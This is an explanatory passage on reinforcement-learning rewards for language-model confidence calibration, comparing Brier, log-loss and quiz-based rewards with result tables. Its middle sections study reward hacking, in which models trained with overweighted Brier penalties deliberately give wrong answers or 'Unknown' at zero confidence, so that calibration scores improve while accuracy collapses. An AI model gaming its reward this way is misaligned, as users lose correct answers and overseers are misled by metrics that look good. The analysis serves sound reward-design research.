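In reinforcement learning, a model samples responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. A developer who wants confidence to match accuracy might use a reward of minus the absolute gap between the two:

reward = −|A − r|

where r is the stated confidence and A is the accuracy. The report that this elicits depends on what A measures.

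If A is the outcome of the single answer, 1 or 0, the gap is the absolute error, which, as shown earlier, is minimized in expectation by reporting 1 or 0. To minimize it, the informed reporter would have to replace 0.9 and 0.3 with 1 and 0, which would raise its ECE from zero to 0.2.

If A is the average accuracy of a large batch, it is about 0.6 for every question, and so is the best report. This reward is worse than ECE, under which the informed and the base-rate reporter at least tie. Here the base-rate reporter has no penalty and the informed one loses 0.3 on every question. (A reward that compares the batch's average confidence with its accuracy has a different fault. Any reports that average 0.6 get full marks, including 0.3 on the stronger half and 0.9 on the weaker.)

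If A is the question's own success rate and the model knows that rate, the best report is the rate itself. In practice the developer estimates the rate from a few sampled answers, and reporting the median of the estimates minimizes the expected absolute gap. With eight samples per question, the median estimate is 7/8 when the true rate is 0.9 and 2/8 when it is 0.3, so the error is small.

The error is larger when the model cannot distinguish the questions it can solve from those it cannot. Suppose it always solves 30% of the questions in the weaker half and never solves the rest, but cannot tell them apart. The median success rate is then 0, so the best confidence to report is 0 instead of 0.3. Questions that a model always or never solves are common. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each training question, 61% of the answers were to questions that the model had solved every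 time or never.

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO; Ma and colleagues, 2026) appears to combine two of these choices. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) describes DCPO's target as a mixture of the answer's own correctness and the success rate among answers sampled for the same question. Tan and colleagues describe DCPO's reward as minus the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed accuracy.

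If both descriptions are right, the reward favours reports that are too far from one half, in both directions. Suppose the mixture weights its two parts equally. On a question with a success rate of 0.9, the target is 0.95 when the answer is right and 0.45 when it is wrong. Most answers are right, so the median target is 0.95. On a question with a success rate of 0.3, the target is 0.65 when the answer is right and 0.15 when it is wrong, and the median is 0.15. These medians are the best reports, and they give an ECE of 0.10. Any other weight on the answer's own correctness also makes the best reports too extreme.

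Squaring the gap removes this fault, because the expected squared error is smallest when the report equals the target's mean, and both targets have a mean equal to the success rate. Wang and colleagues prove that using the mixed target doesn't change the best report for each question under any strictly proper score.

### Confidence before and after answering

That proof covers reports that depend only on the question. A model that states its confidence after answering may have more information to use. Suppose it solves a question half the time, and by checking its work it can sort its answers into those with a 90% chance of being right and those with a 10% chance. If it is trained to minimize squared error against whether each answer was right, the best reports are 0.9 and 0.1, for a Brier score of 0.09. If the target is instead the question's success rate, the best report is 0.5 for every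 answer, which is still perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, so the model is trained to leave out the information from checking. With an equal mixture of the two targets, the best reports are 0.7 and 0.3, which still separate the two groups of answers but understate the difference between them.

Finlay and colleagues avoid the conflict by asking for confidence twice. The model gives one report before reasoning, which they train against the success rate, and one after answering, which they train against the outcome. On a set of mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best alternative that asked only once. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, so its lower ECE did not come from less informative confidence reports.

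A success rate is the natural target for a system that must decide before answering whether to search for help. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) train a predictor of this rate with squared error in two stages. The first stage uses no answer key, and its target is the share of twenty sampled answers that agree with the model's main answer. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake would get a high target, so the second stage corrects the predictor with answers marked right or wrong. With 1,000 marked questions, the method reached about 98% of the performance achieved by training on more than 560,000.

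### Correctness plus a Brier penalty

Developers usually want a model to answer well and to state its confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues combined the two aims in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which uses the reward

reward = y − (r − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The earlier two-line proof for the Brier score shows what this elicits. If the answer has probability p of being right, then

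expected reward = p − (r − p)² − p(1 − p)

= p² − (r − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting p. That expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Lu and colleagues' correction for classifiers that choose their own top category has the same form, with the sign reversed.

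Tan and colleagues compared this reward with one for correctness alone. They tested models on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, and on HotpotQA, in which a model answers questions from ten short texts, two of them relevant. They also modified HotpotQA by removing two texts at random. In a third of the modified questions both relevant texts are missing, so the model has to answer from memory. The table gives their results for Qwen 2.5. Its last column gives the Brier score the RLCR model would get if it always reported its own accuracy as its confidence.

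| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, RLCR | Brier, RLCR | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 0.317 | 0.024 | 0.82 | 0.153 | 0.222 |
| DeepMath-103K | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.569 | 0.047 | 0.66 | 0.224 | 0.241 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 0.335 | 0.123 | 0.58 | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| HotpotQA, modified | 42.0% | 41.7% | 0.551 | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.204 | 0.243 |

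RLCR greatly reduced ECE with little loss of accuracy. On three datasets, its confidence reports were also more useful than a constant report. On the original HotpotQA, however, a constant report of 0.65 would have had a better Brier score than the trained model. The model was overconfident on that dataset by an average of 12 percentage points, probably because its training questions included easy and medium ones, while the test questions were all hard. Subtracting 12 points from every report would lower the model's Brier score to about 0.221, only slightly better than the constant's, so its confidence carried little information about individual answers.

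RLCR can also fail to teach discrimination because the model may rarely try low confidence values during training. In Wang and colleagues' run, described earlier, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's stated confidences were below 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose the model states 0.95 for 99% of its answers to the weaker half, and 0.3 for the other 1%. The signal towards 0.3 is then 25 times smaller than if the model stated the two values equally often.

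Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning on examples that use each confidence value equally often. This improved calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tested. A proper reward determines which report is best, but the model has to try that report before the reward can reinforce it.

### Why a proper score can reward wrong answers

RLCR needs its correctness term because a model that chooses its answer also chooses the event its confidence is scored on, and a strictly proper score makes honest reporting optimal only for a given event. Under the Brier score alone, an honest report on an answer with a 90% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has no penalty, so it scores better than any answer the model isn't certain is right.

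The correctness term also has to be large enough. Give the Brier penalty a weight k, so that the reward is y − k(r − y)². An honest report then earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns nothing. The wrong answer pays better whenever

p < (k − 1)/k

For k = 1 or less, the model never does better by giving up on a question. For k = 1.1, it does better by giving up when its chance of answering correctly is below 9%, and for k = 2, when that chance is below 50%.

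The next table applies this to the informed reporter. "Giving up" means answering wrongly on purpose with a report of 0.

| | Tries every question | Gives up on weaker half | Gives up on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% | 0% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 | undefined |
| Reward, Brier penalty alone | −0.150 | −0.045 | 0 |
| Reward, k = 1 | 0.450 | 0.405 | 0 |
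| Reward, k = 2 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0 |

If the model gives up on the weaker half, its Brier score and AUROC improve and its ECE stays perfect, even though it answers 150 fewer questions correctly. All three measure only how well the stated confidence fits the answers the model gave, so an evaluator also has to check accuracy to detect the loss.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer with report r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one, and assume that both change smoothly. Their conditions amount to the following:

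1. At every report r, the slopes of f and g satisfy r f′(r) + (1 − r) g′(r) = 0.
2. As r rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As r approaches 0, f is at least as large as g.

The first two conditions make an honest report optimal, as in any proper score. The third ensures that a better chance of being right never lowers the average reward for an honest report. If p is the chance of being right, that average is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p). Its slope in p is f(p) − g(p), because the first condition makes the remaining terms cancel. By the second condition, this difference never shrinks as p rises, so if it is not negative at zero, it is not negative anywhere. If f also rises strictly everywhere, the honest report is the only optimal one, and a better chance of being right always raises the average reward.

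For the weighted Brier reward, f(r) − g(r) = 1 − k + 2kr. At r = 0 this is 1 − k, so the third condition holds only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, a right answer stated with zero confidence gets a reward of −1, and a wrong one gets 0.

Log loss, the loss usually combined with a calibration term in classifier training, is less safe here. The penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches zero, so adding 1 for correctness cannot satisfy the third condition at any weight on the log loss. Limiting the confidence values solves this. Tan and colleagues convert reports from 0 to 100 into probabilities no lower than 1/202, which makes a log loss weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, safe.

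Safe rewards can also be built from quizzes. Each quiz has a threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds t. The model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds t, and its reward is its average score over many values of t. A model that states zero confidence abstains from every quiz, and one that states its confidence honestly has an expected score of at least zero on every quiz it answers. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted sum of such quizzes plus constants that favour right answers at least as much as wrong ones. RLCR is the case in which the quiz with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t).

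### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained models with safe and unsafe rewards. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 on the modified HotpotQA. Easy questions keep both relevant texts, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.53 |
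| Correctness, Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.064 | 0.204 | 0.75 |
| Correctness, Brier weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.89 |
| Correctness, log loss weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.97 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.0001 | – |

With a Brier weight of 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model not trying to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. From the second row down, every confidence measure improves as accuracy falls sharply.

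In a more extreme case from the paper's appendix, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on the modified HotpotQA with the Brier score as its only reward. On the hard questions, its accuracy was 0.13%, with an ECE of 0.006, a Brier score of 0.0009 and an AUROC of 0.98. The RLCR version answered 18.9% of the same questions correctly but scored much worse on all three confidence measures, with an ECE of 0.193, a Brier score of 0.174 and an AUROC of 0.81. Most of the Brier-only model's ECE came from the confidence scale, because the lowest confidence the model could state counted as 0.005.

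Unsafe rewards damaged accuracy in some training runs but not others. With a Brier weight of 2, Qwen 2.5 reached an accuracy of 67.1% on BigMath but fell to 0.02% on DeepMath-103K. One possible reason is that it began DeepMath training with an accuracy of only 16%, so giving up was advantageous on most questions from the start. But it began BigMath training at only 25%, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The theory can be used to work out which behaviour a reward favours, but not to predict whether a particular training run will arrive at that behaviour.

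Safe rewards did not always preserve accuracy either. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under these rewards as largely similar to accuracy after training on correctness alone, which is true of most of their Qwen 2.5 results. The exception is a reward that weights all quiz thresholds equally. Training with it gave 26.4% accuracy on DeepMath-103K, compared with 40.6% for RLCR, although it had produced more informative confidence than RLCR on BigMath.

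The size of the incentive may matter here. Under RLCR, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct has an expected reward of p². Raising that chance from 5% to 15% therefore adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 when the reward is correctness alone. The equal-weight reward increases by about half as much as RLCR's. Both always reward a better answer, but only weakly on hard questions, and random variation in training can hide a weak incentive.

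Abstention rates fit this explanation. Before training, Qwen 3 declined to answer 27% of the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA, according to one of the two language models that judged its responses. Training on correctness alone reduced the share to 6%, but RLCR left it at 25%. Users may want the model to decline these questions, since both relevant texts are missing. A developer who wants a model to give up when its chance of being correct is below t can set the Brier weight to k = 1/(1 − t). But the reward would not distinguish an honest "I don't know" from an invented answer with zero confidence, so the developer would need to reward abstention separately.

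A different remedy is to keep the confidence reward from affecting the answers. According to Finlay and colleagues, DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the part of the response that produces the answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. But the same weights produce both, so an update meant for one can still alter the other. Ni and colleagues go further by freezing the original model and training an added component to predict its success. Because this component cannot change the event it predicts, a strictly proper score is enough to make honest reports optimal.
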